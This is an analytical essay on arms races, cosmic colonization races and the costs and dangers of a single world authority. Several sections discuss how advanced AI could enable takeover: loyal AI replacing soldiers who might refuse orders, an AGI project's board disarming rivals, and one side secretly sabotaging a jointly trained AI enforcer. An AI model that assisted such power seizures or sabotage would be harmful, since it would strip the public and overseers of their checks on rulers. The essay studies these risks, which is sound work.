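A mixed strategy is also possible. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) finds that stopping to refuel can extend a probe's journey, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. At 50% of light speed, a line of probes that stopped every billion years would travel 86% farther than a single launch, but stops that far apart allow only a few generations.

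### How much would rivals spend on speed?

Even with few generations, two founders could use a lot of resources racing each other to the same galaxies. But the speed of light limits how much faster extra resources can make their probes. Sandberg assumes that advanced civilizations could convert matter completely into energy. Launching a one-tonne probe at 87% of light speed would then consume 2 tonnes of matter, including the probe. At 99.5% it would take 10 tonnes, and at 99.995% it would take 100.

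Extra speed soon adds very little new territory. At 99% of light speed, a single launch can reach galaxies that are now about 13 billion light-years away, while light could reach about 15 billion. Putting more resources into speed beyond that point can increase the reachable volume by at most about half.

Sandberg also calculates that the mass of one solar system would be enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to each of 10²² stars at 96% of light speed. If rivals wanted to go so fast that the faint background radiation of space began to turn into matter when it struck their probes, they would need the mass of tens of millions of solar systems, assuming the probes were no heavier. That is still a negligible share of 10²² stars, and dust would probably keep the probes far below that speed.

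The incentive to win can remain strong even where the added territory is small. Over a journey of a billion light-years, a probe that travels one part in a billion faster makes up for leaving a year late. If each side can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources can send faster probes to every target and take everything. This may reduce waste, because the weaker side has little reason to enter a race it is sure to lose, but it may also tempt that side to launch early and in secret.

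Leaving immediately isn't always the best way to win, though. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources flies 200 light-years in 240 years. A poorer rival that left at once would need 361 years, but if it first spends some time gathering resources from nearby stars, it can arrive in 214 years and win. In this case, building up nearby systems helps colonists compete, and they would also want to do it in peace.

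According to Sandberg, heavy spending makes sense in two situations. One is a route so dangerous that only an enormous number of probes gives any hope that one will arrive. The other is a race in which both sides have reached the highest practical speed. Each extra probe then adds some chance of arriving first or of getting through when the rival's probe fails.

The lottery resembles the contest over a fixed prize, in which two equal rivals can together use up resources worth half the prize. Here the prize is the reachable universe, but the rivals can use up only galaxies they have already reached. Even if they burned their whole home galaxy on probes, they would lose only one of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. The total loss could grow large only if colonists in each newly settled galaxy burned it in turn to reach the next, and direct launches leave few galaxies for such later rounds.

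### What would remain after the race?

Rivals might keep spending resources on conflict even after every star had an owner. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on an online forum about doing good, considers fights between star systems whose inhabitants collect most of their star's energy. Its author guesses that a defender would need only a fifth of an attacker's effort, and perhaps only a twentieth. Wars might then be rare, but each system would still have to maintain surveillance and a protective field of debris, because an attack with a beam weapon could arrive without warning.

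If the guess is right, a system permanently ready for an all-out attack by one equal neighbour would devote between 5% and 20% of its resources to defence. At 20%, defending against five such neighbours attacking together would take all its resources. Neither ratio comes from a model or an experiment, so the percentages only show how much could depend on the strength of defence.

A much larger loss is possible if people use their resources too soon. Sandberg claims that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰, because the same energy can support much more computation when the universe is colder. Owners who expected an attack might use up their stars now rather than risk losing them. Sandberg's model removes this motive by assuming that claims are secure, since owners can threaten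 to destroy their resources before an invader gets them.

The estimates differ so widely because they rest on different assumptions about travel and security.

| Share of the endowment lost | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Less than one part in a billion | Rivals launch directly at distant galaxies, and whoever arrives first can hold a claim almost for free |
| About 2.5% | Settlers arm as heavily, relative to their output, as the world does today |
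| 5–20% | Every system stays ready for an all-out attack by an equal neighbour, and the forum post's guesses are right |
| More than half | Travel requires many short hops, and hardly anyone stays behind or returns to use what the race leaves |
| Nearly everything | Owners use up their stars early out of fear, and Sandberg is right about the value of waiting |

The 2.5% figure is only an analogy with the present, and Hanson's model allows the "more than half" figure but doesn't predict it. Of the five cases, the race that uses few resources has the most detailed calculations behind it, but they assume that claims are secure. A range from almost nothing to about 20% therefore seems reasonable if long voyages work and defenders have the advantage. Without those two conditions, the evidence doesn't support any upper limit short of a nearly total loss.

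### Destruction that an average leaves out

Steady spending on arms is only part of the risk. A civilization that spends 2.5% of its income on arms this year can still use the rest, and it will have new income next year. But if a war destroys a settled galaxy, everything its people would have done with it is lost too.

The two kinds of loss can go into one estimate. Let w be the share that goes on arms and racing, p the probability of a great war, and d the share of what remains that the war would destroy. The expected loss is

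w + (1 − w)·p·d.

Suppose w is 2.5%, and there is a 10% chance of a war that would destroy half of everything. The expected loss is about 7.4%. Two thirds of that comes from the risk of war, so counting only military budgets would miss most of the loss.

Small risks can also add up over very long periods. If such a war had a one in a million chance of starting in any century, the chance of avoiding it for 100 million years would be only about 37%. The forum post applies similar reasoning to the number of civilizations. If one star system in a million would do something that could ruin the galaxy, about a thousand out of a billion independent systems would do so. The post's examples include self-copying weapons and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light. Its author is about 60% sure that dangers on this scale are real and, on some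 paths of expansion, inevitable. Some could begin with an accident, and an estimate of the waste from conflict should include only those that begin with a conflict.

Distance limits most of these disasters. No weapon can travel faster than light, and under Sandberg's cosmological assumptions, the expansion of the universe will have cut clusters of galaxies off from one another in about 100 billion years. After that, a war in one cluster could not harm any other. The dangerous period for the endowment as a whole is before then, when rivals are spread across many galaxies but can still reach each other.

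## How much of the cost would a single authority remove?

If one authority replaced all independent powers, nobody would need armies to use against rival states. The gross saving is the waste caused by their rivalry, which would end. But the authority would have to spend resources on keeping order and staying in power. The net saving is the gross saving minus these resources and those used to found the authority.

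Independent states already pay for police, courts and officials. Only spending beyond what they would have paid anyway counts against the gross saving.

### What the authority would still have to pay for

Policing might cost less than armies do now. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs check the recordings, and human officers step in if something looks suspicious. He proposes it as a possible defence against individuals who could one day destroy a city on their own. He calculates that the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people that is about $1.1 trillion, or two fifths of what the world spent on its armed forces in 2025. Bostrom thinks the system might even pay for itself by reducing crime and the cost of courts and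 prisons. But he assumes the $140 as a future price and doesn't derive it from the cost of any real system.

The authority would also need to be able to defeat any region or army that tried to break away. Bostrom suggests that a global institution that had made every state give up its nuclear weapons might keep some of its own in case anyone rearmed. The authority would have to guard against its own soldiers too, who would be best placed to overthrow it.

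Control of the world's only government would be an enormous prize, and factions might spend heavily to win it. If that control were worth 4% of world output, two equal factions in a contest over a fixed prize, with m equal to 1, would use up 2% of world output fighting over it.

Accepted rules of succession or a less powerful office could reduce this cost. *Proprietary Public Finance* (Skaperdas 2011) gives the example of medieval Genoa, where the main clans had fought each other for decades. They agreed to hire an outsider each year, called the podestà, to run the administration and police the city. He had too little power to be a useful ally for one clan against the others, and the arrangement seems to have kept the peace for several decades.

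The losses from bureaucracy are harder to quantify. Bostrom thinks they could be larger or smaller than the savings from coordination, depending on the kind of singleton. A superintelligent machine might need hardly any officials. A human world government would be further from the people it governed than national governments are, which Bostrom thinks could make it more prone to stagnation and to drifting away from the public interest.

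A world government might want a reserve of weapons in case an alien civilization came within reach. Independent powers would have the same reason to keep one, so the reserve is not an extra cost of unification, but it does limit the savings. If independent powers spent 2.5% of their output on arms and a sensible reserve took 0.5%, unification could save at most 2% of output.

These costs all use up resources. Rulers may also take rent, meaning income for themselves beyond what governing costs. Rent is a transfer, so it doesn't reduce the total, but it can determine whether the people under the authority gain anything from unity.

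### A model of protection

*The market for protection and the origin of the state* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2010) compares several ways of protecting people from theft and works out who gets the benefit. Skaperdas later solved a version with simple formulas, which give the following results for a population of 100.

Each person chooses to be a producer or a bandit. A producer has one unit of time and spends a share x of it guarding goods, which leaves 1 − x for making them. Guarding lets the producer keep a share x of the goods, so the producer's income is

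x(1 − x).

A producer keeps the most when x is one half, making 0.5 units of goods and keeping 0.25, while bandits take the rest. People change occupation until producers and bandits end up with the same amount each, which happens with 50 of each. Total output is then 25 units, compared with 100 if everyone produced all the time. Of the missing 75 units, the bandits could have made 50, and the producers could have made the other 25 in the time they spent on guard.

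Protection takes less time when people share it, for example by building a wall or keeping a common watch. In Skaperdas's model, the share of output that collective protection keeps safe equals the square root of the average share of time producers spend on it. A quarter of everyone's time therefore protects half of output, which would take half of everyone's time if each person stood guard alone. What happens to the time saved depends on who organizes the protection.

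Producers could form self-governing groups and contribute voluntarily. Everyone in the group benefits from each contribution, so members are tempted to leave the work to others, especially in larger groups. Each person ends up with about 0.30 units in groups of five and about 0.27 in groups of ten, compared with 0.39 if members could bind themselves to contribute the best amount. The remaining bandits also gain, because some of their competitors have gone back to producing.

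Alternatively, a single ruler could hire guards and collect tribute. The ruler profits most by hiring 20 guards, enough to end banditry, while the other 80 people produce. But the producers still spend half their time protecting their goods, now from the ruler. Output rises to 40 units. Producers and guards get 0.25 each, the same as they had without a government, and the ruler keeps the other 15.

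A profit of 15 attracts rivals, and in the fourth arrangement anyone can set up as a lord. Each lord needs warriors as well as guards to take and hold territory. With m equal to 1 and no cost of entry, lords keep entering until there are four and their profits have fallen to zero.

| Arrangement | Producers | Total output | Income of an ordinary person | Who keeps the gain over individual self-protection |
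|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual self-protection | 50 | 25 | 0.25 | There is no gain |
| Self-governing groups of five | about 55 | about 30 | about 0.30 | Everyone, equally |
| One ruler | 80 | 40 | 0.25 | The ruler |
| Four competing lords | 50 | 25 | 0.25 | Nobody, because the lords spend it on warriors |

Konrad and Skaperdas call the last result a "tragedy of coercion". Firms usually compete by offering customers a better deal, but these lords compete by force, and their subjects can't leave. Each new lord therefore adds warriors and reduces output, until rivalry has used up everything that shared protection saved. By Skaperdas's formulas, a second lord would cut total output to about 29, removing more than three quarters of the 15 units that a single ruler adds.

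### Why the population may gain nothing

A monopoly of force in this model saves a lot of resources, and the ruler takes all of them. The producers would like to agree on a fixed tax, which would let them stop guarding their goods and produce more. But the ruler can't credibly promise to stick to it. Skaperdas contrasts the ruler with a private security firm, which customers can safely hire because they can take it to court. Boix (2014), in *State Building in Historical Perspective*, raises the same difficulty for theories in which states begin with a contract between ruler and producers.

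The population could even lose. Suppose the ruler is better than bandits at finding hidden goods, so that a producer who spends a share x of the time on guard keeps only a share x² of the output. Producers then do best by spending two thirds of their time on guard, and each ends up with about 0.15 units. Total output is 30 units, of which the ruler gets about 15.2. That is barely more than the 15 in the milder case, while everyone else together loses about 10.

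The full model also includes praetorians, an elite corps that watches the guards and helps with administration. If a ruler of this harsher kind needed 20 praetorians, output would fall to 24, which is less than with no government. The ruler would still make a profit of about 9, and so would have no reason to give up power.

The claim that ordinary people gain exactly nothing under one ruler follows closely from the model's assumptions, as Konrad and Skaperdas acknowledge. A producer's income depends only on how well the producer can resist, and the main example assumes that people can resist a ruler exactly as well as they can resist bandits. If they could resist a ruler better than bandits, they would share in the gain, although Konrad and Skaperdas can't think of circumstances in which this would happen. Voters who can remove a government might be such a case, but Konrad and Skaperdas leave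 modern representative democracy out of the model, which they think best fits the long period from the beginning of farming until about two centuries ago.

Self-governing groups treat ordinary people best, but in the model they don't survive next to lords. Facing four lords, their members would have to spend three quarters of their time on defence against outsiders. Konrad and Skaperdas found no example in which members of such a group did as well as the lords' subjects, though they don't claim that none exists. Skaperdas suggests that the medieval Italian city-states survived because they were unusually productive.

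A democratic singleton would have no hostile neighbours, so it wouldn't have this problem. But it would still be a large group in which everyone prefers to let others contribute, so it would need compulsory taxes and people to enforce them. Voters would have to keep control of the enforcers.

### Would AI make control cheap?

Much of the cost of internal security is labour, which AI could replace. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of watching a whole population. Robots might also replace soldiers and police. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1.

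In the protection model, guards that cost nothing would free the 20 human guards to produce. Total output under one ruler would rise from 40 to 50, and the ruler's income from 15 to 25. Everyone else would still get 0.25 each.

Paying soldiers and officials also gives the public a check on their rulers, because people who must carry out orders can refuse them. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson cites Ghana as a country that could function well only if the rest of society cooperated with its military rulers. Sufficiently powerful AI might let such rulers replace the people who would not cooperate.

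More recently, several South Korean military commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* credits them with probably preventing something much worse. The same piece argues that large bureaucracies have limited what governments can do to people because they are slow. Some government spending that looks wasteful may therefore protect people from their government.

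Machines loyal to one person would remove both the wages and the chance of refusal. If they also made goods as hard to hide as in the harsher case above, ordinary people's income would fall to about 0.15. The ruler's income would also fall, from 25 to about 18.5, because people would spend more time guarding and less producing. The ruler would benefit from a believable promise to take less, but would have no way to make one.

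How much restraint disappears depends on who the machines obey. Forethought recommends that government AI follow the law, that armies buy their systems from several suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. This duplication and oversight would use up part of the saving.

Policing might also become more expensive. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, governments, and free societies* that AGI could strengthen the state until it is despotic, but also that private groups with AGI could leave the state too weak. An authority faced with well-equipped private groups might have to spend more on security than governments do now.

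### Net saving for whom?

Suppose the world could produce 100 units a year, and independent powers waste 10 of them on conflict. A single authority would end that waste, but it would spend 3 more units on internal security than the separate states did and take 4 more in rent than their rulers did. The last column of the table shows a case in which AI reduces the extra security spending to 1 unit but lets the ruler take 10 units in extra rent.

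| | Independent powers | One authority | One authority with loyal AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict waste | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra internal security | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total resources left | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| Extra rent | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Left for the governed | 90 | 93 | 89 |

The gross saving is 10 units in both cases. Without loyal AI, the net saving is 7 units for the world but only 3 for the governed, who would lose from unification if the extra rent rose above 7. With loyal AI, the net saving for the world is 9 units, but the governed are 1 unit worse off than under rival powers.

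Competition for the rent can also waste part of it. If two factions spent 2 units competing for the 4 units of rent, the total saving would fall from 7 to 5. The governed would still gain 3, as long as the factions used only their own resources.

Whether the total or the governed's share matters more depends partly on what the ruler does with the rent, since the total counts a unit spent on palaces the same as a unit spent on hospitals. The gap between the two measures matters most when the alternative to unification is fairly peaceful. If treaties had reduced conflict waste to 4 units, a single authority without loyal AI would make the world as a whole 1 unit better off but leave the governed 3 units worse off.

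## How could a single world order arise, and at what cost?

The savings in these examples do not include the cost of founding the authority, which depends on how it comes to power. One state might conquer the others or outgrow them. States might also merge by consent, or rivals might hand their weapons to an enforcer they had built together.

### Conquest and federation

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that the world will end up with a single state whichever path it takes, meaning an organization with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. Countries could keep their own armies under its authority and still run their own economies and cultures. To be a singleton, the world state would also need the power to stop members from breaking away, which Wendt thinks it would have.

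Part of his argument is that rival states copy each other's military inventions, which makes war between equals more destructive over time. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, recalls that in 1957 John Herz described the state as a hard shell that had protected its people until air power and nuclear weapons dissolved it. States that can no longer protect their people alone have a reason to combine their defenses.

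Wendt accepts that this reason is too weak by itself. He credits Gregory Kavka with the point that nuclear states can deter each other, so they may prefer a permanent stand-off to giving up sovereignty. And even if every state would be safer under a common power, each might be afraid to submit before that power existed to protect it.

Wendt therefore adds a second force, which he takes from the philosopher Hegel. People and groups want others to recognize them as having rights, and in the long run they will struggle against any order that denies them this recognition. This makes conquest unstable. If the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, Wendt argues, the conquered peoples would eventually have revolted and broken up the empire, unless the Axis had fully recognized them and so created a stable world state. On the peaceful path, states first accept each other's sovereignty,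 then renounce war, then promise to defend each other, and finally make that promise enforceable. Wendt guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt's argument neglects human choice while also relying on it. Wendt calls the great powers arguably the greatest hurdle, because they have the least to gain from a higher authority, but he expects them to give way as weaker states and groups acquire more destructive weapons. The great powers could choose to disarm the weaker states instead. Wendt treats any such setback as temporary, which makes it hard to name an event that would count against his theory.

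Technology could also undermine Wendt's case against conquest, because a conqueror with cheap surveillance and machines that reliably follow orders might be able to suppress revolts indefinitely. Wendt adds, following Hegel, that recognition from a slave is worthless to the master, but this wouldn't matter to a ruler who didn't want recognition.

In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units several thousand years ago, most of them tribes. It now has fewer than 200. But the number has risen since 1945, and the long decline is not enough to predict whether the remaining states will merge. Wendt's main example of merger by consent is the European Union. Merging this way destroys very little, but states seem slowest to give up control of their armed forces, which a singleton would need.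 Wendt acknowledges that EU members have made the least progress in sharing that control.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, a possibility that Tom Davidson explores in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, a country could turn its output into more robots and AI workers, which would produce still more output. Larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

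Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t).

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time in years, and k measures how much size speeds up growth. The table applies the formula to two blocs that share neither trade nor technology. With k at 0.001, the larger bloc initially grows at 6% a year and the smaller one at 4%.

| Years | Output of the larger bloc | Output of the smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
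| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% |

The formula can't hold forever, since it gives the larger bloc infinite output soon after the last row. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. To pull ahead of all the others, a country would need more than half of world output, so that it could refuse to trade with them and still grow faster. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise that to about 70%, if the US gained as much as Britain did in the industrial revolution. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

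The bigger obstacle is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. American AI might, for example, direct workers in German factories to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the US and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

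The winning coalition might then split. Among 100 equal parties, 51 could outgrow the other 49, and 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Parties that foresaw this might refuse to join, although a shared ideology or credible commitments could reassure them.

Outgrowing the rest of the world looks less destructive than war. In one of Forethought's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. If output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. But Davidson sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks even a small nation could succeed with a big enough head start, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Countries that expected to be left behind would have good reason to do both.

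### The first AGI project as a world government

In *AGI and World Government*, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe a much faster version of this route. They assume the builders of AGI can make it do what they intend. Someone must then decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI soon led to far more capable systems, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. Nobody could then force the project to give up any of its power, though it could choose to.

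Whether an AI project could lead to a single world order depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how much the project relies on outsiders. A private company is the least likely to achieve this, because its government could take it over. If one government ran the project, other countries could restrain it by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips until they received a copy of the AI. They would have less leverage over a coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain.

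MacAskill and Hadshar favour a coalition anyway, because it lowers the risk of autocracy. They suppose each leader has a 20% chance of trying to turn the project into a dictatorship, and that all the leaders would have to cooperate to succeed. The risk is then 20% with one leader and 0.16% with four.

The low figure holds only if the leaders' chances of becoming autocrats are independent and each government has a real veto. If a common crisis had a 2% chance of turning all four leaders into autocrats, the risk would be more than ten times as high. If one country hosted the computers and could seize them, the risk would return to about 20%.

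MacAskill and Hadshar would limit membership in a joint project to democracies. They think the US would give up too much power in a project run by all countries, and might proceed alone if other countries pushed for one. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

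Their other argument is about moral diversity. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from there to the whole world multiplies it by only about 80. This measure is crude because the excluded billions may hold views that hardly anyone in the member countries shares.

Each country in the coalition would have a fixed number of votes, because if votes followed population, a country could seize control by creating digital citizens. A country that started with 10 million people and doubled its population every month would outnumber the present population of the Earth within ten months. The votes would also be weighted, because with one vote per country, each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the US. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed weights could become very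 disproportionate as populations changed.

The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organization Intelsat agreed to do. By then, people would have had more time to think about how to govern the world, with AI to help them. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty.

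MacAskill and Hadshar argue only that the possibility of a world government makes these proposals more attractive, and leave open whether they are best overall. Government leadership, for instance, might concentrate power even more, because governments face fewer checks than companies do.

The proposals also face a commitment problem, because once the project was supreme, nobody could force it to renegotiate or to leave outsiders alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Outsiders would have more to bargain with before AGI, but an early agreement wouldn't bind a party that later became unstoppable unless something else enforced it.

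### An enforcer that rivals build together

*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that AI could do the enforcing. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger that a declining power will attack a rising one. The post credits Buck Shlegeris with the idea that AI could end such traps.

Under the proposal, rivals would give up their weapons in exchange for a settlement that reflected their relative strength, and AI would enforce it. The American states created an enforcer by federating, but rival world powers have never trusted any institution with enough force to bind them all. The author thinks an AI in control of weapons could come with strong guarantees that it would follow specific rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. It could also check each side's secrets safely, so bluffing would be less of an obstacle to a settlement.

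The rivals' AI systems could build trust by training a successor together, inspecting each other's inner workings, or keeping the enforcer in joint custody. The trust wouldn't have to be complete. Suppose a rival expects 30 units from fighting and 40 from the settlement if the enforcer honors it. The rival would gain on average by accepting even if there were nearly a 25% chance that the enforcer would betray it and leave it with nothing.

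The author lists several ways the plan could fail. A country might already have bound itself never to bargain. An AI that valued its rival's losses for their own sake would make a deal impossible, though the author finds this case contrived. The more serious problems are that inspecting an AI doesn't by itself reveal how it will behave, that one side could secretly sabotage the jointly trained successor, and that every method of checking must itself be checked. The author guesses, without much confidence, that sufficiently powerful AI could overcome these problems. But the work could be slow, and one power might become dominant first.

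A commenter on *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that as the stakes rise, powers that aren't sure of winning may find the uncertainty intolerable and go to war before they can reach any agreement. The outcome would then depend on whether AI improves coordination faster than it raises the risk that someone takes everything. The author concedes that rapid change makes commitment problems worse, but thinks higher stakes also put more pressure on everyone to negotiate.

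Both effects seem real, and which one is stronger could depend on timing, since sudden shifts in power are the hardest to bargain over. If rivals need two years to build and test an enforcer, and one of them could become supreme in six months, the pressure to negotiate will not produce an enforcer in time. They would have a better chance if they started early or could slow the leader down while they worked.

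### How the prospect of a singleton could cause a war

The danger can begin long before anyone founds a singleton, because rivals may attack if they believe one is coming. Suppose B has 40 units and expects an average of 25 if it attacks A's AGI project. If B waits, A may become a singleton, and otherwise B keeps its 40. The table shows how high the chance of A becoming a singleton could be before B did better by attacking.

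| What B expects to receive under A's singleton | Highest chance of a singleton that B would accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 25 or more | 100% |

A could lower the risk of war by promising B a generous share. But if B thought A had only a 50% chance of keeping a promise of 20 units, the promise would be worth 10 units to B. A could instead hide its progress, but B might then attack even if A's project was failing.

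B also has options short of open war. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that excluded countries might steal the AI or cut corners on safety to catch up, as well as launch strikes. This is one reason they give for offering outsiders large benefits and credible assurances. The table supports this approach, as long as outsiders believe the assurances.

Fear of a singleton could also speed up an arms race, because each side would have more to win or lose. In the earlier examples, two equal states each spent 2.5% of their income on arms when they disputed a province, but 50% when everything they produced was at stake. Much of the waste that a singleton is supposed to end could therefore occur in the race to found one or to avoid living under someone else's.

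Leaders might have very little time to avoid a war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of the 20th century happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

These dangers of founding a singleton matter more if the damage is permanent. In the earlier example, a single authority left the world with 97 units a year instead of 90. If founding it took a war that destroyed 300 units, or three years' potential output, the extra 7 units a year would make up the loss in about 43 years, a short time for a civilization that might last millions of years.

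Permanent ruin is different, because no later savings can make up for it. If the attempt to found the authority had more than about a 7% chance of ending in ruin, the world would do better on average to keep its 90 units. That limit assumes that independent powers would never cause such ruin themselves. If they had a 5% chance of doing so, the break-even risk would rise to about 12%.

### Whose values would rule?

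The way a singleton comes about also determines whose values guide it.

| Route | Who would set the rules | What would put them in that position |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | The victor | Military strength and a willingness to use it |
| Outgrowing the rest | The leading country or bloc | A lead in AI and a willingness to keep technology from others |
| First AGI project | Its governing board | A seat on the board when the project succeeds |
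| Federation | The member states | Something to offer that the other members want |
| Jointly built enforcer | The parties to the settlement | Enough weapons to make others bargain with them |

None of these routes selects directly for good values, and some favour bad ones. A country that cared about the prosperity of others would be reluctant to withhold its technology from them, so it would be less likely to outgrow them. Forethought points out that withholding technology would conflict with many American values and would be easier for a small group that had seized power. Federation at least requires consent, although the strongest states can demand favourable terms before they join.

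A negotiated settlement would probably preserve more variety than a conquest. Suppose three leaders command 50%, 30% and 20% of the world's military power. If they fight until one wins, that leader's values may rule everywhere. If they settle, each might control a share of the future proportional to their strength. But everyone else would depend on what the three leaders chose to give them. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that leaders whose AI was loyal to them personally, and not to their countries, could take everything from the rest of humanity and make the arrangement permanent.

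The author expects settlements to last, because parties that have found acceptable terms would rather give up force forever than leave the balance of power open to a later challenge. The parties could still leave culture and ideas free to change if they valued an open future, or use the same enforcer to lock in their preferences there too if they didn't.

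## Could a tyrannical or mistaken world order be undone?

Most oppressive governments of the past had freer or stronger neighbours, which often helped to end them. The economist Bryan Caplan examines the worst cases in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković (2008). Totalitarian governments use terror, propaganda and control of the economy to try to remake human nature. They killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones didn't last very long, and Caplan asks whether this was luck.

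### What has ended bad governments

Governments have fallen or changed course for many reasons. The table shows which of these would still operate under a singleton.

| Cause of change | Example | Would it still operate under a singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Military defeat ended Nazi rule after 12 years | No |
| Emigration | Communist states restricted travel abroad | No, because there is nowhere else to go |
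| Outside examples | Soviet officials saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier | No |
| Deaths of rulers | Stalin's successors killed far fewer people than he did | Yes, unless rulers stop ageing or machines take over from them |
| Revolts and refusals | South Korean commanders refused orders in 2024 | Yes, unless machines replace the people who could refuse |
| New technology | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | Yes, unless the authority controls or stops invention |

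Caplan thinks outside examples mattered greatly. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and would probably have ruled for life if he had avoided wars he couldn't win. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, but their successors changed course. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let China's farmers return to something close to private farming. Mikhail Gorbachev, a reformer, came to power in 1985, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

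Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. This suggests that the system was not simply unworkable. In Caplan's view, the new leaders could have kept it going but chose not to. Senior officials were especially likely to see the outside world for themselves, and many lost faith in their own system.

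A regime that cuts itself off from the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, stops learning from other countries and may fall so far behind that one of them can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without anyone overtaking it. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would also be more stable than the regimes of the twentieth century. Several independent powers therefore protect people much better if at least one of them is free.

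The evidence for all this is thin. The communist governments of the Soviet bloc fell together, so Caplan counts their collapse as basically one observation.

He doubts that better surveillance would have made these regimes last longer, since they already controlled their populations and the real danger came from secret sceptics inside the party. Brain scans or genetic tests that kept sceptics out could have helped much more, as could medicine that stopped the leader from ageing. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. But most dictators also face coups and foreign enemies. For a ruler safe from both, ageing would be the main limit, and removing it could make a much bigger difference.

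### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also gives the probability under several conditions.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
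| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |

These numbers are Caplan's own judgements, and he acknowledges that they involve guesswork. They imply that he gave the world at most about a 20% chance of uniting, since he put the risk at 25% if it unites and 5% overall. Someone who is sure that the world will unite, as Wendt is, but otherwise agrees with Caplan should put the overall risk at about 25%.

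Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically but might later decay, and there would then be no free country outside it. He thought it highly implausible that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest, because others would copy the breakthrough too quickly. If he was wrong, a world government could begin as a dictatorship, and the 25% estimate might be too low.

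Caplan also worries that people could use exaggerated fears of catastrophe to argue for a world government that turns out to be worse than the danger. Totalitarian movements typically claim that some terrible danger justifies great sacrifices. Fear of endless arms races could be used in the same way.

### Kant and the problem of distance

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant held that independent states with no law above them are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting. He still preferred this to a universal monarchy, in which one power outgrows the others and absorbs them. He argued that laws lose their force as the territory they cover grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and eventually collapse into anarchy.

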